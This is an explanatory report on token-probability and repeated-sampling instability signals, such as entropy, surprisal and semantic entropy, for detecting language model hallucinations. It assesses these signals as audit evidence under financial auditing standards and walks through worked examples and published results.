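# Instability Signals During Text Generation as Audit Evidence of Language Model Reliability

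## What is being measured, and what an auditor needs from it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one short piece at a time. Before writing each piece, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece. When several options share most of the probability, instead of one having nearly all of it, asking the same question twice may produce different answers. An instability signal is a number that rises when the output is less settled. An engineer computes it from the model's probabilities or from repeated answers to the same question.

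Companies use language models in health care and finance, where small errors can have serious consequences, and the models produce far more text than people can check by hand. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, argue that even manually reviewing a random subset is unlikely to be enough in high-risk uses, and they look for automatic scores that identify the answers most likely to be wrong. Instability signals are candidates for such scores, and those that need only the probabilities from a single answer require almost no extra computation.

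An auditor, meaning anyone who has to reach a conclusion about a system on other people's behalf, must decide what can be concluded from a high or low value of an instability signal. Much of the confusion comes from treating "the model gave the same answer again" as if it meant "the answer is right".

### How a model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It draws them from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model makes a single choice. The model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores can be negative and need not add up to any particular value. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each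 result by the total of the results, so that the probabilities sum to one.

Take the question "In which month does winter begin in Australia?" and suppose, to keep things small, that only three tokens are in the running. Scores of 2.00 for "June", 0.75 for "December" and 0.05 for "July" become probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. (June is right. December is what someone in Europe might blurt out.)

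A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so it gives "June" every time. Sampling draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.7 gives "June", one from 0.7 to 0.9 gives "December", and anything higher gives "July", so a draw of 0.83 gives "December". The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position based on the text so far, including "December". Ordinary generation never goes back to replace a token, so the rest of the answer will probably build on "December", and a single draw can change a whole paragraph.

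A deterministic algorithm generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed and the same sequence of draws give the same numbers. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the scores themselves involve no chance under controlled conditions. If the model, the text, the settings, the seed and the numerical details of the computation are all fixed, a sampled answer is as reproducible as a greedy one. A customer of a commercial service may not be able to fix all of these.

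Temperature, written T, is a setting by which the software divides every score before applying softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities in the example are unchanged. At T = 0.5 they sharpen to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they flatten to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not the order of the tokens. A temperature of 0 would require dividing by zero, so software that offers it usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.

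Services that reveal these probabilities often report them as log probabilities. The natural logarithm of 0.7 is −0.36, that of 0.2 is −1.61 and that of 0.1 is −2.30, so values closer to zero mean more probable tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which becomes tiny for anything longer than a line. Logarithms are convenient because they turn this product into a sum. Many services return no probabilities, as Bouchard and Chauhan point out, so their users have to compare repeated answers instead.

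Token entropy is a single number that measures how spread out the probabilities are at one step. It is zero when one token has all the probability. For three months with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.80 (in natural-log units), compared with a maximum of 1.10 if the months were equally likely.

### Repeatable, stable, correct

Suppose an engineer runs the winter question with a fixed seed, the draw comes out at 0.83, and the answer is "December". If she runs it a hundred times, she gets "December" every time, because the fixed seed repeats the same draw. The run is repeatable, meaning that the same request to the same system gives the same output. But the hundred runs provide only one sample of the model's possible answers.

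If she changes the seed for each of the hundred runs, she should see "June" about seventy times, "December" about twenty and "July" about ten. Stability is whether the answer stays the same when she samples again under stated settings. Its simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of answers that match the most common one, which is about 0.7 here. So this system has perfect repeatability but middling stability. Greedy decoding would also hide the middling stability, because it would return "June" all hundred times even though the model gives June a probability of only 0.7.

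Another model, trained almost entirely on text from the northern hemisphere, might give "December" a probability of 0.98 as the month when winter begins in Australia. Its answer would be stable across seeds but wrong. More resampling would not reveal the error, because it only gives a better estimate of the model's own probabilities, whether or not the answer they favor is correct.

An answer can also be correct without being especially stable, as when a draw of 0.4 gives "June" with the original model. It can also be stable when the run is not repeatable. A service with no seed setting might return "June", "In June" and "It starts in June" to three identical requests. The answer is the same each time, but the text is not, so anyone who compares only the raw text will count three different answers.

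A vendor who calls a system "consistent" or "reproducible" could mean any of these things, so an auditor should find out which, and what the vendor held fixed during the test. Hydari and Iqbal make the related point that determinism is not the same as quality. Replication is a separate research question about whether another team, with its own code or models, finds the same relation between a signal and errors.

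### Hallucinations and the errors behind them

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported, and evaluators differ in which of the two they test for. Bouchard and Chauhan count any nonfactual content as a hallucination. For a model that summarises a document, an evaluator may instead check whether the document supports each statement. "Winter begins in June in Australia" passes the factual test but fails the support test if the document never mentions Australia. Two teams can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same text without either making a mistake, so a rate means very little unless the team states which test it used.

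Bouchard and Chauhan treat detection as a yes-or-no classification problem and separate grading a response from scoring it, which people often confuse. A grading process compares each response with the facts and labels it 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if it does not. A scorer assigns the response a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system predicts a hallucination whenever the confidence falls below a chosen threshold. An instability signal can supply only the score, because the grade depends on the facts.

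The usefulness of that score depends on the kind of error. A model asked for the birthday of an obscure town councillor may answer 3 March, then 19 August, then 7 November if its training text never contained the date. These errors are arbitrary, because the probability is spread over many dates and each answer is a random draw from them. The "December" answer at 0.98 is a stable error, a wrong answer that the model repeats because it has high probability. Stable errors could come from a popular misconception in the training text or from a fact that has since gone out of date. Resampling exposes arbitrary errors almost by construction, but it makes stable errors look like knowledge. The mix of the two in a given system therefore limits how many of its errors any instability signal can detect.

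Some instability involves no error. The prompt "Name a winter month in Australia" has three correct answers, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over June, July and August has high entropy but is always right.

### What auditing standards require of evidence

Financial auditing standards give usable tests for whether information is good enough to support a conclusion. The international standard is ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) reissued its national version in February as *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026). The American counterpart is *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies.

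Both texts govern audits of financial statements, so applying them to a language model's logs is an analogy. Standard-setters are still considering assurance over AI. According to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board met in June and discussed adding "AI and cybersecurity assurance" to its catalogue of technology matters.

Audit evidence is the information on which an auditor bases a conclusion. Under both standards, it must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. Suppose the evidence is one line in a company's log: *winter question, answer token, entropy 0.80*.

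**Relevance** is the connection between the evidence and the claim under test. In XRB's inventory example, evidence that goods exist does not replace evidence of what they are worth. Similarly, an entropy of 0.80 is directly relevant to the claim that the model was unsettled at that token. It is indirectly relevant to whether "June" is correct, but only if someone has shown that entropy and error are correlated for this kind of question. Under PCAOB's text, relevance also depends on timing and level of detail. A value from March is weak evidence about October if the vendor replaced the model in between, and a monthly average cannot settle a dispute about one answer.

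The direction of the test also matters. An auditor who suspects that a company has understated its debts cannot find the missing ones by checking those recorded in its books. Similarly, an auditor who reviews only high-entropy answers will miss confident mistakes. Under PCAOB's rules on selecting items, auditors who pick items for a special characteristic cannot project the results to the whole population. The error rate among flagged answers therefore cannot be applied to the rest, and estimating the error rate for the rest requires a sample that includes unflagged answers.

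**Reliability** depends on where the evidence came from and how it was obtained. In general, evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than second-hand evidence, and originals are more reliable than conversions. The company produced this log line, so under AS 1105 the auditor would test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. Stored probabilities help with the accuracy test, because anyone can recompute 0.80 from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in a minute, which auditors call recalculation. Independently running the model again is reperformance, a more demanding check that requires access to the same model and settings.

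The number 0.80 alone allows neither. An auditor also can't tell from it whether the company computed entropy before or after applying the temperature. If the company computed it after, the same three scores give an entropy of about 0.35 at temperature 0.5 and 1.02 at temperature 2. The auditor also needs to know whether the log is complete, including whether it covers every request or only those that finished without an error.

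Often the log probabilities come from an outside model vendor, and the company only stores them. A recent paragraph in AS 1105 fits this case well. It covers electronic information that a company received from an external source and gave to its auditor. The auditor has to understand the source and the company's process for handling the information, and then test either whether the company modified it or the controls over that process. The paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from Wisconsin's institute of accountants (WICPA).

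**Sufficiency** concerns the quantity of evidence, and higher stakes require more of it. A model that drafts dosage instructions needs more evidence behind it than a gardening chatbot. A single entropy value is too little. Ten thousand would measure the model's uncertainty very precisely, but they still wouldn't check whether its output is correct. Under PCAOB's text, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality (ISA 500 has the milder "may not"). Evidence of a different kind helps more. If low entropy and an independent fact-check both point to reliable output over a proper sample, each strengthens the other. If they conflict, the auditor has to do further work to resolve the conflict and may not just keep the more convenient result.

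The IAASB published a draft revision of the international text in August. IAASB (2026) asks for responses by 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. The Australian standard-setter's summary, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), describes two changes that would matter for machine logs. Auditors would have to evaluate relevance and reliability, which they now only have to consider, and information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied audit procedures to it. On that reading, an entropy log would not be audit evidence until an auditor had tested it.

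A related gap concerns the tools that audit firms use. After roundtables on technology and quality management, IAASB (2026) concluded that its quality standards remain a strong foundation but that firms need more guidance on tools with limited transparency or "non-deterministic outcomes". A language model that samples its answers is one such tool.

### Measuring whether a signal tracks errors

Entropy can be relevant to correctness if graded answers show that the two are related. Researchers use a few measures to describe this relationship.

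- **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.
- **Coverage** is the share of answers that a rule accepts, for example all answers with entropy below 0.6.
- **Selective risk** is the error rate among the answers that the rule accepts.
- **Rank correlation** is the degree to which two orderings of the same items agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match.

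In a small example, five answers have entropies of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and the answers at 0.3 and 1.0 are wrong. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher entropy in four of them, so the AUROC is about 0.67. A rule that accepts answers with entropy below 0.6 accepts three of the five, so its coverage is 60%. One of those three is wrong, so the selective risk is 33%, compared with an error rate of 40% when all five are accepted.

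AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing signals, but it doesn't measure how often a system is wrong. A system that errs once in a thousand answers can have the same AUROC as one that errs on every other answer. An auditor who has to state how often accepted answers are wrong needs both selective risk and coverage, since a rule can look very safe by accepting almost nothing. The meaning of a rank correlation depends on which two orderings it compares. A high correlation between entropy and error rate across questions is evidence about errors, but a high correlation between two instability signals shows only that they rank questions similarly, which they can do perfectly even when the model is confidently wrong.

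## Signals from a single run: token probabilities and entropy

The instability signals that take the least computation need only one answer and the probabilities the model produced while writing it. A trace lists these probabilities in order, with one entry per token.

### Three numbers for one step

Surprisal is a measure of how improbable the chosen token was. At step t it is

s_t = −log p_t(chosen token)

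Token entropy takes in every token v in the vocabulary, chosen or not:

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

For the gap between the two likeliest tokens, some researchers subtract the probabilities and others subtract their logarithms:

gap_t = p_t(first) − p_t(second), or log p_t(first) − log p_t(second)

A small gap means an unsettled step, so an engineer who wants a signal that rises with instability has to reverse the gap's sign. Surprisal and entropy are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

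In the winter question, "June", "December" and "July" had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.80 nats whichever month the software draws. The surprisal is 0.36 nats if it draws "June" and 1.61 if it draws "December", so it depends partly on chance. Entropy is the average of the possible surprisals, weighted by each month's probability (0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80). Greedy decoding removes the element of chance because it always picks the most probable month, "June".

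The gap in probability here is 0.5. At a step where one token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the gap is almost the same, 0.49, but the entropy is 2.65 nats. The gap is good for detecting when the top two candidates are almost equally likely, but it is a poor substitute for entropy when the likely failure is a guess among many names or dates.

Normal entropy levels differ so much between models that a raw value means little unless one knows which model produced it. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with greedy decoding on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Mean token entropy was 0.12 nats for the DeepSeek model, 0.37 for Qwen, 0.57 for Llama and 0.68 for Gemma. A threshold of 0.5 nats would flag an average Llama or Gemma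 answer but hardly ever a DeepSeek one. Lower entropy doesn't make DeepSeek's answers more truthful, and Adeseye and colleagues warn that very low entropy may raise the risk of confident errors.

### From one step to a whole answer

An answer of T tokens has T entropies and T surprisals, and an auditor usually wants one number. The common choices are an average, a total or a maximum:

mean entropy = (1/T) Σ_t H_t

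total surprisal = Σ_t s_t

peak entropy = max_t H_t

Total surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. Dividing it by T gives the mean surprisal, and raising *e* to that power gives perplexity, a standard measure in language modelling.

Averages work badly when a single token decides whether the answer is right. Suppose a model writes a twenty-token sentence about the opening of a bridge. Nineteen tokens have an entropy of 0.02, and the last digit of the year has an entropy of 1.50, roughly that of an even choice among four or five digits. The mean is 0.094. A sentence in which every token has an entropy of 0.094 has the same mean, although the model was fairly certain of every token. The maximum distinguishes the two sentences, since it is 1.50 in the first and 0.094 in the second.

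Real traces often resemble that of the bridge sentence. When Adeseye and colleagues ran a DeepSeek model, 90% of tokens had an entropy of 0.018 or less, but the highest value was 2.38.

*TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly such spikes are associated with wrong answers. It sorted 1,876 answers into three groups by average token risk, then split each group by how far the riskiest stretch rose above the answer's average. Among answers with a low average, 22% of those with small spikes were wrong, compared with 55% of those with large spikes. Some of that difference may come from average risk, which was slightly higher in the half with large spikes (0.090 against 0.064). Among answers with a high average, the difference was much smaller, with 85% wrong when spikes were small and 90% when they were large.

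Replacing mean entropy with peak entropy made almost no difference overall in the main comparison by Xu and colleagues, which tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on questions from four datasets. Across the four, AUROC was 0.734 for mean entropy and 0.735 for peak entropy, while total surprisal reached 0.758. Peak entropy was better on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MLQA (questions in several languages), and mean entropy was better on TruthfulQA and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). A spike in entropy can come from uncertainty about a date, but it can also come from a harmless choice between "big" and "large".

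These formulas assume that the full list of probabilities is available, but a commercial service may return only the highest few. Surprisal can still be computed if the list includes the chosen token, and the gap needs only the top two probabilities. Entropy depends on all of them, so the usual workaround is to rescale the returned probabilities to sum to one. If a service returned only "June" and "December", rescaling would give 0.78 and 0.22, and the entropy would drop from 0.80 to 0.53.

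Rescaling the probabilities of the k most likely tokens to sum to 1 never gives a higher entropy than the full distribution, and the result cannot exceed log k. For five tokens the maximum is 1.61 nats, however widely the model spread its probability. An auditor can still see how much probability is missing if the record keeps the original values. If they sum to 0.9, for example, the tokens left off the list held the other 0.1.

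Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tested how truncation affects a signal by recomputing it from shorter lists of tokens. On 300 maths problems with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, AUROC fell from 0.657 with fifty tokens to 0.635 with twenty and 0.626 with ten. On a full test set with six models, going from 100 tokens to twenty never lowered AUROC by more than 0.012. Twenty tokens are therefore probably enough for ranking answers. The shortest list tested had ten tokens, so these results give little assurance about services that return only five.

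### Adding the shift between steps

Entropy does not depend on which tokens hold the probability. Suppose one step gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the next step gives the same tokens 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Both steps have an entropy of 0.80 nats, yet the favorite has changed. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures this kind of change by comparing each distribution, P and Q, with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

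JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_v P(v) log(P(v)/M(v)) + ½ Σ_v Q(v) log(Q(v)/M(v))

The midpoint in the example is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The first sum is 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or 0.392 + 0 − 0.139 = 0.253. The second sum is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is 0.25 nats. Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with no token in common give the maximum, log 2, or 0.69.

Chen and colleagues built an instability index by adding this shift to the entropy. They proposed that a model's reasoning sometimes breaks down partway through an answer, and that when it does, the token probabilities should shift abruptly and uncertainty should be high.

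1. At each step, save the probabilities of the 50 likeliest tokens and rescale them to sum to one.
2. Compute the entropy of that list, H_t.
3. Compute D_t, the JSD between this list and the one from the previous step. A token that appears in only one of the lists gets a probability of zero in the other.
4. Add the two: I_t = D_t + λH_t, with λ = 1.
5. Take the highest value in the answer as the peak score: S = max_t I_t.
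6. Record the relative position of the peak, ρ = t*/T, where t* is the first step at which I_t reaches its maximum.

In the three-token example, the second step scores 0.25 + 0.80 = 1.05. Chen and colleagues set λ to 1 for every model and task without tuning it, which removes one way of inflating the results.

The example makes the divergence term look more useful than it is. In real text, consecutive steps fill different positions in a sentence. When a model puts nearly all the probability on "New" and then on "York", D_t is close to its maximum although nothing has gone wrong. If this happens throughout ordinary text, the highest D_t will be much the same in every answer.

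The ablation by Chen and colleagues fits that account. With Llama-3.2-1B on 300 problems, the divergence was nearly constant across answers, and its peak alone had an AUROC of 0.511, close to chance. They suggest that this is because the truncated lists overlap too little from one step to the next. Peak entropy alone reached 0.650, and the full index reached 0.657 (95% confidence interval 0.553 to 0.756). The divergence term therefore added nothing measurable here, and an engineer with only peak entropy would lose very little.

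Chen and colleagues also ran six models on two full datasets. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 grade-school maths problems, and they counted an answer as correct if its last number matched the reference. The 7,405 HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, and for these they compared the first line of the output with the reference answer.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AUROC of S | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC of S |
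|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43% | 0.673 | 48% | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71% | 0.687 | 63% | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 0.692 | 70% | 0.675 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | 0.714 | 41% | 0.568 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42% | 0.643 | 54% | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 0.644 | 68% | 0.654 |

On HotpotQA, the score worked better in the larger models of each family. This pattern did not hold on GSM8K, where the smallest Qwen model had the best result of all.

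A longer answer has more chances to reach a high peak, so S partly measures length if wrong answers tend to be longer. To control for this, Chen and colleagues took the peak over only the first 50 tokens. On GSM8K the AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.09 in every model but stayed above chance, and on HotpotQA it hardly changed. The drop on GSM8K could mean that length had inflated the score or that the later tokens contain real information about errors, and this control can't distinguish the two.

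Their smaller runs are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-1B got 12% of the first 300 GSM8K problems right under greedy decoding, compared with 43% on the full set. The choice of problems can't explain so large a difference. Something else probably differed between the runs, so the 0.741 that the small run reached at temperature 0.7 should not be compared with the values in the table.

On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the relationship reversed: higher instability went with right answers, and the AUROC was 0.054. Chen and colleagues attribute this to answers that were stable but wrong. The model got only about eight of 300 questions right (2.7%), so the AUROC is a very rough estimate. Still, anyone who applies the index to a new task should first check whether higher instability goes with right or wrong answers.

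The position of the peak is the most original part of the work, but it has the least evidence behind it. Chen and colleagues took 100 GSM8K answers from Llama-3.2-1B, this time using the full vocabulary, and grouped them by the peak's position, ρ. The model was right in 46% of answers where the peak fell in the first quarter, 35% where it fell in the second quarter, and 14% where it fell in the second half. They call early instability "corrective" and late instability "destructive", reasoning that after early instability the model still has enough tokens left to settle on a sound line of reasoning.

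But only 14 of the 100 answers had a late peak, and two of those were right. The ordering held when the cut-off points were moved and when the position was measured within the first 50 tokens, but both checks reused the same 100 answers. ρ also depends on the total length, so it can't be computed until the answer is finished. Logging the position takes almost no effort, but a much larger test would be needed before acting on it.

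A sudden near-tie between the top two tokens is not a warning in itself. Chen and colleagues pooled 900 answers (300 problems under three decoding settings) and measured the log-probability gap between these tokens at the peak. The gap shrank by 1.82 from the previous step in right answers and by only 1.05 in wrong ones. One reading is that a right answer often involves one sharp decision and then continues smoothly.

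### Three alternatives

TRACE, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps more of the order in a trace. It combines three quantities into a risk score:

R = 0.40 E + 0.40 W + 0.20 L

E is an entropy score that gives more weight to earlier tokens. W is the highest entropy over any window of four tokens, so it captures local spikes. L is total surprisal divided by the fourth root of the number of tokens, a compromise between a total and an average. For a 16-token answer with a total surprisal of 2, L is 1, whereas the average is 0.125. The confidence score, exp(−R), can rank answers but is not the probability that an answer is right. Xu and colleagues used the same weights for all tasks and models.

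Their second version, TRACE+, replaces the fixed weights with a logistic regression on features of the trace, including its early and overall entropy, its slope and the length of the answer. The regression must be trained on graded answers. On the four datasets with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TRACE averaged an AUROC of 0.772 and TRACE+ 0.792, compared with 0.758 for total surprisal.

Token order contributes a little to TRACE's performance. When Xu and colleagues changed the positions of the risk values but kept the values themselves, its score fell from 0.772 to 0.755. Removing answer length from TRACE+ lowered its score more than removing any other feature, from 0.792 to 0.757. TRACE+ still ranked first within groups of short, medium and long answers, so it detects more than length, although length accounts for a good part of its advantage.

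They repeated the comparison on seven more models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and three tasks. TRACE+ averaged 0.817, against 0.764 for the best rival on each model. Much of this gap comes from one combination, Qwen2-57B on SVAMP, where TRACE+ scored 0.848 and the best rival 0.567. In the other 20 combinations, TRACE+ ranged from 0.016 worse to 0.046 better than the best rival for that combination. The average gain there was small, about 0.016, though the comparison is demanding because it picks the rival with hindsight.

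The kind of error affected detection more than the choice of method did. TRACE+ had an AUROC of 0.927 for wrong numbers and arithmetic slips, 0.836 for wrong names and text spans, and 0.607 for unsupported factual claims. These results give auditors decent support for using TRACE+ to catch misquoted figures, but very little for using it to catch unsupported claims.

TRACE+ should be trained on graded answers from the task it will be used on. When Xu and colleagues trained it on three of four tasks and tested it on the remaining one, it still ranked answers about as well as the best competing method, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated when that task was MLQA or TruthfulQA.

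Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, address the problem that normal entropy levels differ between models. They first pool the token entropies from a model's faithful answers, as a judge has labelled them. For any value z, let F(z) be the share of those entropies at or below z. A new answer then gets a Calibrated Entropy Score:

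CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(peak entropy))

If the answer's mean entropy is higher than 85% of the reference entropies and its peak is higher than 99% of them, the score is √(0.85 × 0.99) = 0.92. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the test rejects the hypothesis that the answer's entropies come from the reference distribution and flags a hallucination. Because the score uses percentiles, an entropy of 0.5 nats can be normal for a Gemma model but unusually high for a DeepSeek one.

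Villani and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, the test's error rates shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The proof treats token entropies as independent draws, which they concede is not strictly true. The score is also easy to mistake for a formal p-value, but F describes single tokens. In a good answer, the highest entropy among fifty tokens will typically sit near the 99th percentile, compared with about the 87th for the highest among five, so length affects this signal too.

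The researchers tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 model-dataset pairs. The models included open ones of 1 to 13 billion parameters, GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1-nano classified all the answers as faithful or hallucinated, including its own. The entropy distributions of faithful and hallucinated answers differed significantly in 72 pairs. After the researchers removed the difference in means, the shapes differed in all 80. But the differences were small. The largest distance between the two cumulative curves had a median of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

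This extra information about shape improves detection only slightly. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score's AUROC averaged 0.665 across the eight datasets (range 0.568 to 0.792), compared with an average of 0.660 for perplexity. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 0.678 and 0.674. Villani and colleagues built the reference from the same 500 answers they used to measure performance. This would normally be a serious flaw, but it probably matters less here because a version that pools all the answers, without any labels, did just as well.

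Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, go to the other extreme and keep a single step. They find the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:", and compute the entropy of its 100 likeliest options:

φ_first = 1 − H_first / log 100

The result is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. The winter question gives 1 − 0.80/4.61 = 0.83. An even split between two names gives 0.85, so the value can look reassuring even when two answers are equally likely. The value is useful for ranking answers, but setting any threshold requires graded examples.

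Gabriel and Wang tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. The models answered from memory, and a larger Qwen model graded the answers. First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA, or 0.820 overall. Sampling ten more answers and measuring how many agreed in meaning gave 0.793 and used about eleven times as much compute for generation. The advantage of first-token confidence was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches sampling.

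This success depends on answers that begin with the decisive word. Xu and colleagues tested a similar signal, the probability of the first token, and found an AUROC of 0.806 on TriviaQA but only 0.580 on MLQA and 0.590 on TruthfulQA. If a model starts with "The capital of Australia is", the probability of its first token doesn't measure its confidence in the city. Even when a model answers directly, the first token may not identify the answer, because "George" begins the names of several American presidents.

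### Choosing a signal

First-token confidence is the natural signal to try first for short factual answers that open with the name or date itself. Total surprisal is a sensible choice when answers open with filler or when the first token could belong to several candidates, because it includes every token. It was also the strongest simple signal in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. The reference-distribution test is poorly suited to short answers because Villani and colleagues report that it loses power below ten tokens, and many trivia answers are shorter than that.

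A single score is not enough for a long text. An average over several paragraphs will hide a doubtful date, while a maximum becomes less informative as the text grows. Suppose that one token in a thousand has an entropy above 2 nats even in faultless writing. If tokens were independent, a 128-token answer would have a 12% chance of containing such a token, and a 3,000-token report would have a 95% chance. Computing a peak or short-window score for each sentence and logging its location makes more sense, because a reviewer then knows which figure or name to check. This advice is based more on arithmetic than on experiments, because Villani and colleagues and Gabriel and Wang tested only short answers.

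For reasoning chains, peak entropy is the simplest signal with some support, and the index of Chen and colleagues does about as well. On GSM8K, the index ranked answers from models of up to 8 billion parameters with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71, which is enough to decide which answers to review first but far too weak to justify accepting an answer without review. An engineer should report the peak over the first 50 tokens beside the overall peak, since comparing them may reveal an effect of length. Chen and colleagues capped their main runs at 128 tokens, but a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers will nearly always produce a high peak somewhere, so the engineer would have to score its chain in segments and test the segment scores against graded answers.

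## Signals from repeated runs: agreement and semantic entropy

Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about both facts and wording. A model that splits its probability between "Winter begins in June" and "June is when winter begins" has high entropy at the first word, although both sentences name the same month. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers by meaning avoids this problem, but it requires generating several answers to each question.

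### From repeated answers to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the prompt, the model version and the sampling settings, with a temperature above zero (its value affects the scores).
2. Draw K answers, each from a separate request with its own seed, so that no answer can influence another.
3. Reduce each answer to the part that matters. For a maths problem this may be the last number in the text. For a free-form sentence it means sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning.
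4. Compute a score from the sizes of the groups.

If group i contains n_i of the K answers, the two usual scores are:

agreement rate = max_i n_i / K

entropy = −Σ_i (n_i / K) log(n_i / K)

The second formula gives answer entropy when responses are grouped by identical extracted answers, such as the same number. When they are grouped by meaning, it gives count-based semantic entropy, which many papers call discrete semantic entropy.

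Suppose ten answers to the question about winter in Australia split into seven for June, two for December and one for July. The agreement rate is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.80 nats. If the grouping software wrongly merges December with July, the entropy falls to 0.61 and the agreement rate stays at 0.7. If it instead wrongly splits the seven June answers into four worded "June" and three worded "It starts in June", the groups have sizes 4, 3, 2 and 1. The agreement rate drops to 0.4 and the entropy rises to 1.28.

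The agreement rate is easy to explain, but it depends only on the largest group and ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. Splits of 7–3 and 7–1–1–1 both have an agreement rate of 0.7, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94. The first split has one serious alternative to the majority answer, while the second has three weak ones and looks more like guessing.

Both scores describe the question, not the answer a user received. If the user got "July", the agreement rate is still 0.7, even though only one in ten of the repeated answers matches. An auditor examining a single answer should therefore also ask for the share of repeated answers that match it.

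Long answers rarely fall into neat groups, because two answers can agree on some facts and differ on others. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, splits each answer into separate claims and compares the answers in pairs. Agreement is the number of claims the two answers share divided by the number of distinct claims across both. If two answers make four claims each and share three, they contain five distinct claims and score 3/5, or 0.6.

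### Grouping by mutual entailment

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, grouped two answers together if each entailed the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" alone asserts nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". They judged entailment with DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither.

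The software compares each answer in turn with one member of each existing group, adds it to the first group that matches, and opens a new group if none matches. Ten answers with the same meaning need nine comparisons, and ten that all differ in meaning need 45. Each comparison may take two entailment checks, one in each direction.

Kuhn and his co-authors labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the classifier was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. Small error rates add up over several comparisons. If each of nine comparisons had an independent 95% chance of being right, all nine would be right only 63% of the time.

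Some errors in semantic entropy arise because answers differ in detail. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the software put them in separate groups. The resulting entropy marked a correct answer as a likely hallucination.

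For short answers about people's lives, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which merges two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would fix the BSkyB case, but it can make the result depend on the order of the answers, so two analysts with the same answers could report different values. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", and the software compares each new answer with the first member of each group. If "1998" comes first, both dates join its group and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 March 1998" contradicts it and opens a second group, so the entropy is 0.64 nats.

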